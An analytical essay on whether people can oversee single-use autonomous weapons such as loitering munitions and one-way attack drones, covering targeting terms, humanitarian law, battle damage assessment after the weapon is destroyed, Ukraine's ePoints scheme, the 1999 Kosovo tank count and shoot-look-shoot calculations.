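# Human oversight of single-use autonomous weapons

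## Single-use weapons and the argument that they cannot be overseen

A single-use weapon destroys itself when it strikes. In the air, such weapons are uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead, which fly into the target and explode. Soldiers and journalists also call them expendable, one-way, suicide or kamikaze drones. The Ploughshares Monitor's *How one-way attack drones challenge security norms in Ukraine* (2023) describes an early example from 1849, when an Austrian army besieging Venice launched hundreds of balloons carrying incendiary bombs on timed fuses. The wind blew most of them off target and some back towards the launch sites. The Kettering Bug, an early pilotless aircraft of the First World War, was meant to deliver its explosive charge by crashing, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions In Focus* (2017).

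Some of these aircraft now carry sensors and software that can pick out a target with no person choosing it. This raises the question of whether people can supervise such a weapon well enough to answer for its effects. Single-use weapons seem especially hard to supervise, because an aircraft that has blown up cannot send back a picture of the result or attack again. Some people conclude that nobody can oversee such a weapon once it selects its own targets.

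### Four kinds of armed drone

A loitering munition is a single-use aircraft that can wait or search over an area before it attacks. One example, the Switchblade 300 made by the American company AeroVironment, is small enough for infantry to carry and flies for about 15 minutes while an operator watches its video. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), which catalogues 24 models, puts the Switchblade's price nearer to $50,000 than to the $6,000 some press reports gave.

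A one-way attack drone usually flies to a location that its crew fixed before launch. The best known is Iran's Shahed-136. These drones steer mainly by satellite navigation, with inertial sensors as a fallback against jamming, according to *One-way attack drone* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Drone Wars' *Small drones, big problem* treats loitering munitions as a subset of one-way attack drones, while the Vertical Flight Society (2023) uses the two terms as synonyms. The difference that matters for oversight is whether somebody fixed the destination in advance.

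According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, a first-person-view (FPV) drone sends its operator live video from an onboard camera. The operator steers the drone into the target. One model, Russia's Knyaz Vandal Novgorodsky, trails a fibre-optic cable so that jammers cannot cut the link. The Institute for the Study of War puts Ukraine's output of FPV drones in 2025 at close to three million and Russia's at around two million. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's output at 4.5 million a year and its average use at more than 200,000 a month. The estimates differ widely, but both suggest that FPV drones are used up in bulk, more like ammunition than aircraft.

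A reusable armed drone releases a weapon and can return after the strike. The American MQ-9 Reaper, which carries Hellfire missiles, is the standard example. Some variants cost about $32 million, according to Bode and Watts, so they are too expensive to lose in every attack.

### Expendable and autonomous are different properties

A single-use weapon does not necessarily select its own target, but older definitions combined the two properties. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defined a loitering munition as a weapon launched into a general area to find a target of a given class, with no person choosing which one. They found only one model in service that met this definition, Israel's radar-hunting Harpy. The term now also covers weapons that do not select their own targets. Bode and Watts (2023) found that manufacturers advertise most loitering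 munitions as needing an operator's approval for each strike.

An autonomous weapon system, under a definition close to the US Defense Department's, identifies, selects and engages a target without further human intervention once activated. Weapons can be autonomous or not and expendable or not, and real systems exist in all four combinations.

| | A person selects the target | Software selects the target |
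|---|---|---|
| **Single-use** | Switchblade 300, Shahed-136, most FPV drones | Harpy; Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (retired in the 1990s) |
| **Reusable** | MQ-9 Reaper, Bayraktar | Aegis, Patriot and Goalkeeper in their automatic modes |

The Shahed-136 belongs on the left because a person chose its destination, even though no one can do much about it afterwards. The bottom-right cell contains defensive systems that can engage incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft by themselves while a crew supervises. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such systems. The interceptors and shells do not come back, but the launcher and radar survive, and the crew can see what happened and switch the system off.

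Some weapons fit the table badly. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* notes that certain loitering munitions can land inert if they find no target, and crews can then refuel them for another flight. These are single-use only in the sense that a strike destroys them. Some small drones can drop a grenade and fly home on one mission, then carry a fixed charge into a target on the next, so whether they are expendable depends on how the crew loads them. The PMK-2, a sea mine in Russian and Chinese service, releases a torpedo when a ship passes, and the torpedo then homes on a target that no person chose. Scharre and Horowitz thought the PMK-2 was closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine.

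A harder problem with the autonomy axis is that outsiders often cannot tell where a weapon sits on it. In 2021 a United Nations panel appeared to say that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked militias in Libya without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator performs every mission. But Bode and Watts point out on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross that STM had earlier advertised the aircraft as having "both autonomous and manual modes". The same aircraft could therefore be classed as autonomous or manual, depending on a setting that nobody outside the unit can check.

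### The targeting cycle, the loop and the law

Militaries divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The list grew out of a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) records that "engage" and "assess" were added later. Finding means detecting a possible target, fixing means establishing what and where it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. Targeting means deciding whether to attack and with what, engaging means carrying out the strike, and assessing means determining its effect.

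The weapons differ in how many steps of the cycle they take part in. A Reaper can contribute to all six. A Shahed-136 performs only the engagement, because people completed the earlier steps before launch. An autonomous loitering munition performs every step from find to engage in a single flight. Every single-use weapon is destroyed before the assessment starts.

Assessment is slow and specialised even when the aircraft survives. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the task mainly to the intelligence division and an assessment team at the air operations centre, and warns that it may lag behind operations because people must plan how to collect evidence, then process and analyse it. It also separates deliberate targeting, which staff normally plan 72 to 96 hours ahead, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that emerge during the day's operations.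 A searching weapon has features of both, because staff can schedule its launch days in advance but the weapon finds its target during flight.

A second set of terms describes where people stand in relation to the machine, and Scharre and Horowitz's definitions are the usual ones. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops and waits for a person. With a human "on the loop", it proceeds by itself while a person monitors it and can halt it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the US policy often cited as requiring a human in the loop contains no such requirement. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the concept helped with simple, linear systems but is no longer useful.

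International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, sets the standards an attack must meet. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

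### What oversight consists of

Oversight of a weapon consists of four abilities. Authorising means deciding that an attack may go ahead, with enough knowledge of the target and the weapon to make that decision. Intervening means stopping or redirecting the attack between launch and impact; a command to call it off is called an abort or wave-off. Verifying the result means finding out afterwards what the weapon hit and what effect it had, which militaries call battle damage assessment. Correcting and holding to account means acting on that knowledge, for example by striking again after a miss, withdrawing a faulty weapon, or disciplining or prosecuting the people responsible.

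In practice, some of these abilities can exist without the others. The operator of an FPV drone typically watches the target until impact, which gives as much control over a single strike as any weapon offers. The Institute for the Study of War observes that this should allow greater care, but that Russian FPV drones have hit civilians so often that the practice is known as "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that the tactics amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity. The operators were fully able to authorise strikes and to intervene, and the failure lay in what they chose to attack and in their commanders' response or lack of one.

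The loop vocabulary covers only two of the four. "In the loop" refers to authorising and "on the loop" to intervening, and neither covers what follows the explosion. Published accounts of human control tend to have the same gap. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and interaction between human and machine during use. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) calls for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the action is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators. On its face, a military could satisfy either list without ever examining the results of a strike.

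### The argument

The case against overseeing single-use autonomous weapons goes as follows.

1. The strike destroys the weapon.
2. So nobody can assess the result of the strike.
3. So no second attack can correct an error.
4. Oversight requires assessment and correction.
5. So nobody can oversee the weapon.

The opening line is nearly true by definition, except for aircraft that land unused. The wording of the later lines needs more careful reading. A destroyed weapon cannot report its own result, but "nobody can assess" holds only if no other sensor or person could observe it. A second attack could come from the same weapon or a different one. An error could be a miss or a hit on the wrong target, and these call for different remedies.

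The meaning of "the weapon" also shifts, from the munition in the opening line to what has to be, in the conclusion, something that people could in principle supervise. Scharre and Horowitz count the launcher, sensors, targeting process and communications links as parts of a weapon system, along with the munition. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Horowitz also distinguishes munitions, platforms and whole operational systems when he asks whether human accountability for autonomous weapons is possible. Nearly everything else in a weapon system can survive the loss of one munition.

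The argument depends mostly on the claim that oversight requires assessment and correction. The weapon's destruction does not prevent humans from authorising an attack or intervening in it, because both happen beforehand. Anyone who thinks human control before impact is sufficient will reject the claim, and then it hardly matters whether the other premises, about assessment and second attacks, are true.

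### Shells, missiles and what searching adds

None of the five lines mentions autonomy. This is a problem for the argument, because artillery shells, the Hellfire missiles that a Reaper releases, and Javelin anti-tank missiles are also single-use. Deptula's *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* describes the Javelin as a "fire-and-forget" weapon with automated infrared guidance. Scharre and Horowitz note that fire and forget has been the norm for projectiles since the sling and stone. The ability to redirect or abort a projectile in flight is recent, and only some missiles have it. Some cruise missiles fly for hours, and the people who launched them may have no current information about the target when the missiles arrive.

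If the five lines were sound as they stand, nobody could oversee artillery either. Scharre and Horowitz made a similar complaint about the minimum standards for human control that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, proposed in 2014. They said that the standards, applied strictly, would have banned whole classes of weapons in use since the catapult. A defender of the argument could accept the conclusion about artillery and say that its oversight has always been poor, but it is more promising to add a premise about what changes when a weapon searches for its own target.

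A loitering munition differs from a homing missile in how long it can search and how large an area it can cover. Scharre and Horowitz note that its sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than the missile's. The HARM, an American missile that homes on radars, is in the air for about four and a half minutes, and it is useless unless the crew already knows of a particular radar to fire it at. The Harpy attacks the same kind of target but can fly for at least 2.7 hours, so its crew can launch it without knowing of a particular radar. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes a version he considers feasible now, in which a munition flies to an area, turns on its seeker and looks for Russian tanks with an algorithm trained on that one category of object. The person who launches such a weapon approves a place, a period of time and a target profile,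 which is the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as marking a target.

That means a person who authorises a searching weapon decides less than one who aims a gun, and it also makes the strike harder to verify. A gunner whose shell bursts out of sight still knows the aim point, and so where to send an observer. After a searching weapon explodes, someone first has to work out where it struck and what its software took for a target. The anti-personnel loitering munitions that Bode and Watts surveyed can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A circle with a 50-kilometre radius covers nearly 7,900 square kilometres, though a crew would normally confine the weapon's search to a small part of that.

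Long flight can also help the people overseeing the weapon. While the data link holds, the operator of a loitering munition can watch a suspected target for a while and call off the strike if a civilian car arrives, which a gunner cannot do with an ordinary shell.

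## Assessing damage after the weapon is destroyed

The argument's second premise is that nobody can assess a strike's result once the weapon has blown up. Whether this is true depends on what there is to assess and whether anyone observed the strike by other means.

### What an assessment has to establish

Western military doctrine divides battle damage assessment into three stages. Analysts first assess physical damage, meaning whether the weapon hit and what it broke or burned. They then assess functional damage, meaning how well the target can still do its job and how long repairs would take. Finally, they estimate the effect on the target system, the wider network the target belonged to. After a strike on an air-defence radar, for example, a photograph of a shattered antenna may be enough to show the physical damage. The functional damage depends on whether the crew has a spare antenna,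 and the effect on the system depends on whether neighbouring radars can cover the gap.

A single picture may show physical damage clearly, but the later stages of assessment need several sources and people who understand the enemy's equipment. Uganda's army assigns intelligence analysts, field engineers, weapon experts and target analysts to damage assessment, according to a note in *Proportionality and precautions in attack* (2017). A camera over the target helps mainly with assessing physical damage, even if the aircraft carrying it survives, so losing the weapon removes one source for that stage.

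Assessing civilian harm is a separate task, which militaries have often only partly defined. The Iraq Inquiry's *Civilian casualties* describes a 2001 British targeting paper in which damage assessment was expected to support "an authoritative statement about the proportionality and legality of the attack". The paper defined collateral damage as unintended damage to people, equipment or facilities that were not justifiable military objectives, but did not explain how to work out the number of civilian casualties. INEW (2022), a campaign network on explosive weapons, objects more generally that damage assessments are "not designed as tools to assess humanitarian impacts".

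Assessing a strike's military effect and assessing its civilian harm overlap in places. *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* (2017), by a study group of the International Law Association, takes "damage" to civilian objects to include loss of function. Its example is a power station that supplies both a town and a military compound. Analysts who work out how much electricity the station can still produce also learn something about the town's blackout, but nothing about who was inside the building.

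### Video from the weapon itself

Many single-use drones send live video to their operators, so the operators have some evidence from before the explosion. In the typical clip from the war in Ukraine, a drone chases a tank or a soldier, a flash marks the hit, and the screen turns to fuzz (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The clip can show what the target looked like, whether it was moving, and who was nearby.

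The video feed from a single-use weapon ends just as the damage begins. A drone flying at 30 metres per second, with a camera taking 30 frames per second, travels a metre between frames, so even over a perfect link the final frame usually shows an intact target. The warhead may then fail to explode, or explode against a tank's protective cage and leave the tank working. The tank may be a decoy. The blast may kill someone who was never in the frame. People have to infer what happened from a last frame that is evidence only of what the weapon was about to hit.

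Video of the weapon's approach is poor evidence of the strike's effect but good evidence of whether the weapon chose the right target. If software mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle, a clear final frame from ten metres away will probably reveal the mistake, whereas a photograph of the burnt wreck taken the next day may not.

Often there is no such video. Radio-controlled drones can lose their link in the last seconds, when they drop behind trees or a ridge, and jammers can cut it earlier. A fibre-optic cable avoids both problems as long as it does not snap. A one-way attack drone that steers by satellite navigation and carries no camera has no picture to send. If a crew sends a loitering munition to search without a data link, its seeker may form a good image of the target, but the image is lost with the weapon. This last case matters most for the argument because it is also the one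 in which no person saw the target beforehand.

### A second drone overhead

Ukrainian FPV crews commonly work with a reconnaissance drone, often a small commercial quadcopter. Its operator finds the target, helps guide the strike drone in, and keeps filming after the explosion. Within seconds the crew can see whether a targeted vehicle is burning or driving away, and whether anyone climbs out. The quadcopter can usually stay for some minutes more before its battery runs low and it returns with its expensive camera. Together the two aircraft find, strike and observe the target, roughly as a Reaper drone does alone.

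The volume of this footage is very large. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian officials credited drones with more than 80 percent of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. It also describes Avengers, a Ukrainian software platform that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and fixed cameras. Neither figure measures how many strikes a second drone observed. Observers would have to cover over 6,500 flights a day, based on the Australian Army Research Centre's estimate of Ukraine's FPV use. This would require a great many trained crews, even though one quadcopter can watch several strikes in succession.

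Those crews are targets themselves. The Cipher Brief mentions a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to seventy percent of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, a Russian unit that hunts them. Fog, wind and jamming also keep observers away, and a quadcopter with a range of a few kilometres cannot follow a Shahed-136 for hundreds. A roof or a line of trees can hide the result even from an observer directly above.

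A searching weapon is harder to film because nobody knows in advance where it will strike. The observer must either fly with it throughout the search or receive the target's location once the weapon has selected it. Both are feasible in principle, but flying with the weapon gives up some of the labour savings that make such weapons attractive.

### Satellites, intercepts and people on the ground

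Satellite images are often the best early evidence of damage from strikes deep in enemy territory. They suit large fixed targets such as fuel depots, bridges and hangars, because analysts can compare images from before and after the strike. Getting an image may take hours or several days, depending on when a satellite passes and whether cloud covers the site. Radar satellites can take images through cloud, but these are harder to interpret. Small targets are difficult to assess with either kind of image. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, about the best sold commercially, a seven-metre tank hull is about 23 pixels long. An analyst might recognise a burnt vehicle but could seldom tell whether its gun still worked. A vehicle that survived may also have driven away before the satellite passed.

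Intercepted signals provide more information about whether a target still functions. Attackers may hear a unit call for ambulances or report to headquarters that it has lost a gun. This evidence can come within minutes if the attackers are listening and can read the traffic. The unit can deny them the evidence by using encryption or field telephones, and it can send false reports if it suspects eavesdropping. Signals can also be ambiguous. When the radar-hunting Harpy attacks, the radar may stop transmitting because the munition destroyed it or because the crew switched it off. The attackers can be sure of the outcome only if the radar transmits again, which shows that it survived.

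People on the ground usually provide the fullest evidence, but it is often the slowest to arrive. They can tell a tank from a decoy, read serial numbers, and talk to survivors. There may be no substitute for their evidence when people die inside buildings. Residents sometimes post pictures within an hour, but a proper inspection normally has to wait until the attacker captures the area or the fighting stops.

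The information that reaches outsiders is also skewed toward attacks that harm civilians. A committee set up by the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal (ICTY) reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign entirely from documents. It found enough information for a preliminary view of incidents in which civilians were killed or injured, but very little usable information on attacks that harmed no civilians. If a weapon strikes the wrong building and nobody is inside, there may be no record of the error, even though it is the same targeting error as striking an occupied one.

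### Ukraine's points for video

Ukrainian military units submit videos of their strikes to earn points under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also called ePoints. They spend the points on new equipment in a government online shop, the Brave1 Market. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other country has a similar system. Operators upload their videos to Delta, a military command system, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills*, and the government awards points only after someone has confirmed the hit.

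By late August 2025, units had used points to order drones and electronic warfare systems worth over UAH 1 billion, according to *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, 2025). Less than a year into the updated programme, the total had passed UAH 33 billion (roughly $750 million) and included more than 500,000 drones, according to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence). Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) reports that about 95 percent of drone units take part. Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market* reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade, the first unit to receive drones through the shop, waited only six days for them.

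So crews have a strong reason to document what a destroyed drone did. The early scale that Euromaidan Press reported gave 20 points for damaging a tank and 40 for destroying one. The attacking drone's final frame can't show which happened, so a crew that wants the higher award has to keep another camera on the tank after the explosion. In effect, the government is rewarding crews for evidence that would be impossible to get if the second premise were true. The scheme began with drone strikes, and the government later added reconnaissance and then "verified results" by snipers, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

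The incentives also have drawbacks. The head of Brave1, the agency behind the competition, summed up its philosophy as "The more you destroy, the more you receive." Crews supply the footage themselves and benefit from a generous reading of it, so accuracy depends heavily on the reviewers. Points also steer crews towards whichever targets currently earn the most. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that by August 2025 a tank was worth eight points and a drone pilot 25. A crew whose drone hit an empty field, or a civilian's car, presumably gains nothing by submitting the clip, so the footage is a poor basis for estimating how often a weapon fails, even though it records successes well.

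Reviewers may also count the same target twice. If two crews hit the same tank an hour apart, each has a genuine video ending in a flash, and the second strike may look like a kill even if the first had already disabled the tank. Because everyone uploads to one system, reviewers should be able to spot the overlap by comparing times and map positions, though this is harder when smoke covers the scene or the fields look alike. Outsiders cannot estimate how common double counting is from the published totals, which record orders and deliveries rather than separate targets.

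### The tank count in Kosovo

Air forces had a similar dispute over strikes by aircraft that returned to base, long before cheap drones existed. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslav forces in Kosovo for 78 days. Its pilots claimed 181 hits on tanks, according to a critic's letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the headquarters of the US Air Forces in Europe considered 124 of those plausible.

After the war, a special team spent weeks searching Kosovo on foot and by helicopter. Newsweek published figures from the team's work in May 2000. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) reported that the team had logged 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had "confirmed". Newsweek called this a cover-up. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, responded that the supposedly suppressed report was a working draft, dated 3 August 1999,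 that covered only mobile targets.

NATO had already published a revised count in September 1999. A British minister repeated it to Parliament the following May (Hansard, 2000), and General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, defended it at a briefing reported in The Independent.

| Number | What it counts | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| 181 | Hits on tanks that pilots claimed | Letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine |
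| 110 | Tanks that NATO had claimed, according to press reports | The Independent |
| 93 | Tanks and self-propelled guns that NATO judged destroyed or damaged | Hansard |
| 26 | Tanks (14) and self-propelled guns (12) with physical evidence of destruction | Hansard |
| 13 | Tanks destroyed, according to NATO's critics | The Independent |

Part of the dispute came from comparing figures that counted different things. The well-known figure of 14 counts only tanks whose destruction left physical evidence, while the 93 includes self-propelled guns and vehicles that were merely damaged. A fairer comparison is between 93 and 26, which leaves 67 vehicles that NATO confirmed from "multiple sources", including tracks on the ground.

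The air force's defenders attributed the missing wrecks to the Yugoslav army's withdrawal before the team arrived. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* points out, the team could examine only the equipment that remained in Kosovo. This explanation is plausible, but the absence of a wreck is equally consistent with a miss. The critic also alleges in the letter that staff could build a case for only 77 kills, and reached 93 by taking 16 strikes first logged as multiple hits and recounting them as separate kills. If this is right, the staff had the same double-counting problem that Ukraine's reviewers face now.

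Kosovo suggests that an aircraft's survival does not ensure accurate damage assessment. The pilots came back, but their claims were still almost twice the official count. Fast jets at 15,000 feet do not linger over a target, and a Reaper circling for an hour would have produced better evidence. The assessors lacked a camera that stayed over the target and early access to the ground. American defence officials recognised part of the problem at the time. In June 1999 they ordered a study of damage assessment across the services, because procedures existed for fixed targets but little effort had gone into mobile ones since the 1991 Gulf War.

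### Whether the law requires an assessment

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main rules on precautions in attack as a list of duties (Quéguiner, 2006). These duties apply before and during the attack, and none of them requires anyone to check the result. The drafters could have included such a duty, since the First Geneva Convention of 1949 already expressly required armies to search for the wounded after an engagement.

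A duty to assess might still follow indirectly. The International Law Association's study group holds that attackers must estimate civilian harm from what they knew, or should have known from all available sources, at the time of the attack. A natural inference is that these sources include the results of earlier strikes. Suppose a force has launched the same munition two hundred times, and in ten cases the software attacked farm vehicles. A commander planning the next launch near farms should expect this to happen again. If the force never examined its results, the commander would not know about the pattern, but it would be strange if that ignorance put the commander in a better legal position.

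The counterargument is that no rule expressly requires attackers to produce information about the damage, and that the law deliberately avoids hindsight. *Proportionality and precautions in attack* notes that these duties apply at the time of the attack. When they ratified the protocol, Canada and Ireland declared that commanders' decisions may not be judged on information that came to light later. Spain declared that decisions need rest only on the relevant information available at the time. On this reading, attackers must use the information they have but have no duty to produce more.

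The reply seems correct for a single strike but is weaker for a series, because what a force learns from one attack is available before the next. In their declarations, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand refer to information "reasonably available" to commanders, which gives less protection to a force that could have sent a quadcopter and chose not to. The law probably contains no duty to assess every strike, but there is a reasonable case for checking a sample of results when a force uses the same weapon repeatedly and can observe them. The case is stronger for a searching weapon, because the commander relies on a target profile whose real error rate becomes clear only in use.

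Even a complete damage assessment would not be enough to determine whether an attack was lawful, because a reckless attack may kill nobody and a lawful one may cause many deaths that nobody could have foreseen. Nasu (2025) distinguishes how forces apply the law during operations from how outside reviewers apply it afterwards. Commanders need damage reports to make their next decision, and reviewers need them to reconstruct the previous one.

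Some states have made a political promise that goes further than the treaty text but is not legally binding. INEW's *Implementation Framework* (2024) lists collecting and sharing data on civilian impact among the commitments in the international declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. The campaign group Article 36 argues that tracking casualties in real time allows forces to adjust during an operation.

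### When nobody can assess the result

Damage can often be assessed after the weapon is destroyed, as Ukrainian crews routinely do after drone strikes, but it is harder when the weapon has no data link and searches a large area. If a crew sends such a munition to search a box ten kilometres square behind enemy lines, it knows the box, the target profile, and the time by which the fuel must have run out, but not whether the munition attacked a tank, attacked a bus, or crashed in a wood. A reconnaissance drone that scans a strip 500 metres wide at 60 kilometres an hour covers 30 square kilometres an hour, so it would need more than three hours to search the box once, assuming that nobody shot it down. It might then find several burnt patches, with nothing to connect any of them to that munition.

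Nobody can reliably assess the result of a strike when the weapon sends back no data and no other observer is in place. The people who plan the launch can often avoid this by keeping a data link open or sending an observer, and if they can do neither, they can decide not to launch. Civilian harm inside buildings is harder to assess, because even a crew with perfect video of a collapsing roof may not learn who was under it until someone reaches the rubble.

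## Second strikes and the correction of errors

The argument's third premise is that no second attack can correct an error. "Correcting" an error can mean three things. A crew that misses a tank can attack it again. A force that finds its munitions misidentify tractors as tanks can stop launching them. The third meaning is undoing the harm after a strike has killed the wrong people, which no weapon can do, whether or not it survives the attack.

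A second attack can correct only a miss. If a munition has hit a bus, firing another does not help, and the useful correction is to cancel the next launch. After a miss, the use of single-use weapons does not usually prevent a second attack, because a different munition can carry it out.

### Shoot, look, shoot

Military analysts use the term shoot-look-shoot for firing, checking the result, and firing again only if the target has survived. *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004) gives the example of a weapon with a 90 percent chance of killing its target. Two shots fired together raise the chance to 99 percent. A crew that fires the second shot only if the first fails has the same chance but uses an average of 1.1 shots.

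The saving is larger with a less reliable weapon. Suppose a crew has four rounds, each with a 50 percent chance of a kill. If it fires all four together, the chance that they all fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent, so the chance of a kill is 93.75 percent. If it fires them in turn and stops at a confirmed kill, it always uses the first round and has a 50 percent chance of needing the second, a 25 percent chance of needing the third and a 12.5 percent chance of needing the fourth. On average it uses 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 rounds instead of four. The chance of a kill is still 93.75 percent, because the crew gives up only after four failures.

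A crew in a hurry can fire two rounds, check the target once, and fire the other two if necessary, using an average of 2.5 rounds. None of these calculations depends on an aircraft returning, so the rounds could be missiles from one Reaper or FPV drones from a crate.

It depends on the crew knowing whether the target is dead. *Probability models for battle damage assessment (simple shoot-look-shoot and beyond)* (Jacobs and Gaver, 1997) describes damage assessment as judging when further shots are necessary, and adds that it is not free of error. The crew wastes rounds if it mistakes a dead target for a live one, and stops too soon if it makes the opposite mistake. The table shows what happens to the four-round example when the crew gets one look in five wrong.

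| Crew's assessment | Chance of a kill | Average rounds used |
|---|---|---|
| No look, four rounds together | 93.75% | 4 |
| Always right | 93.75% | 1.875 |
| Takes one dead target in five for a live one | 93.75% | 2.08 |
| Takes one live target in five for a dead one | 81.2% | 1.62 |
| Makes both errors | 81.2% | 1.81 |

Firing at wrecks wastes about a fifth of a round on average. Stopping too soon lowers the kill probability by about 12.5 percentage points. Stopping too soon also lowers the average number of rounds fired, so a unit that judged itself by ammunition saved would think it was doing better.

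Sometimes a crew either sees a clear kill or learns nothing. Glazebrook and Washburn describe a model of this situation by Manor and Kress, who had fibre-optic guided missiles in mind. Suppose the crew can confirm four out of five kills. Of every ten rounds with a 50 percent chance of a kill, five fail, four produce a confirmed kill, and one kills without the crew finding out. Without confirmation, then, the target is still alive in five cases out of six, and another round makes sense. When there are several identical targets, the best policy is to fire next at whichever unconfirmed target has had the fewest rounds. A crew that gets no feedback from its munitions can only spread its rounds evenly.

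The 93.75 percent figure also assumes that each round fails independently. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, separates scatter, which differs from shot to shot, from a bias that affects every shot, such as an error in the target's location. A bias can produce a tight group of impacts in the wrong place. In an extreme case, the rounds always land where the crew aims them, but the reported location is right only half the time. Four rounds then have the same 50 percent chance of a kill as one, because if the location is wrong, all four miss. Checking after the first impact is worth much more here, since it may show the crew that the location is wrong. Washburn and Kress (2009), in *Shooting with Feedback*, observe that feedback between shots can even reveal something about the weapon that is firing.

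### Follow-up strikes and salvos in practice

At short range, Ukrainian crews often have enough drones and a good enough view of the target to shoot, look and shoot again. Their monthly use of FPV drones grew roughly twentyfold between 2024 and 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. The ePoints scheme also gave them a reason to strike a damaged tank again.

Nobody outside the units knows how many drones a typical kill takes. Ukraine's military claims that its drone units hit 33,019 Russian soldiers in December 2025. According to Forces News (2026), its commander in chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, told reporters that the figure was verified, largely from drone footage. The count is Ukraine's own, and it doesn't include the drones that missed.

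Crews rarely have the same choice against defended targets hundreds of kilometres away. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports Ukrainian one-way drones reaching refineries and factories as deep as 1,600 kilometres inside Russia, but Ukraine launches them in large salvos because defenders stop most of them. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites an estimate by RUSI, a British defence institute, that about a tenth of the drones arrive even when they have saturated or broken the defences. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian news site, a raid of 100 to 150 drones on a well-protected target gets about ten through. The site reports a price of $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, so each arrival costs roughly $200,000 to $1.2 million. Ukraine often sends the drones mainly to exhaust the air defences before cruise missiles or heavier drones follow.

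Published hit rates range from about 7 percent to 75 percent, and many come from the people selling the weapons. Trimble (2026), in *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*, reported figures from Iryna Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian company that makes the FP-1, a long-range one-way attack drone. The president of Shield AI, which sells the Hivemind piloting software, gave the highest rate in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* provides an outside count of Russian launches.

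| Weapon | Rate | What the rate counts | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP-1, when first used | About 70% | "Success", undefined | Manufacturer, in Trimble |
| FP-1, June 2026 | 10% | "Success", undefined | Manufacturer, in Trimble |
| Munitions with Hivemind software | 75% or more | Strikes on targets in real conflicts | Software's manufacturer, in Aviation Week |
| Shahed-type drones, December 2025 | 17.27% | 886 hits from 5,131 launches | Institute for Science and International Security |
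| Ukrainian drones against well-protected targets | About 7–10% | Arrivals from 100 to 150 launches | Analysts and Ukrainian officers, in dev.ua |

Terekh's 10 percent is more believable than most manufacturers' figures because it is bad for business, although she also reported signs of improvement. The 75 percent for Hivemind needs independent confirmation, and nobody can compare it with the other rows without knowing the targets and defences involved. A weapon with a low rate can still be useful. Plichta, who studied Ukraine's one-way drone attacks between June 2022 and January 2025, found that the attacks imposed severe costs on Russia even though the drones were vulnerable to air defence.

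None of these figures measures how often a weapon attacks the wrong target. A Shahed that reaches its programmed coordinates presumably raises the rate even if a block of flats stands there, while one that gunners shoot down over a field lowers it.

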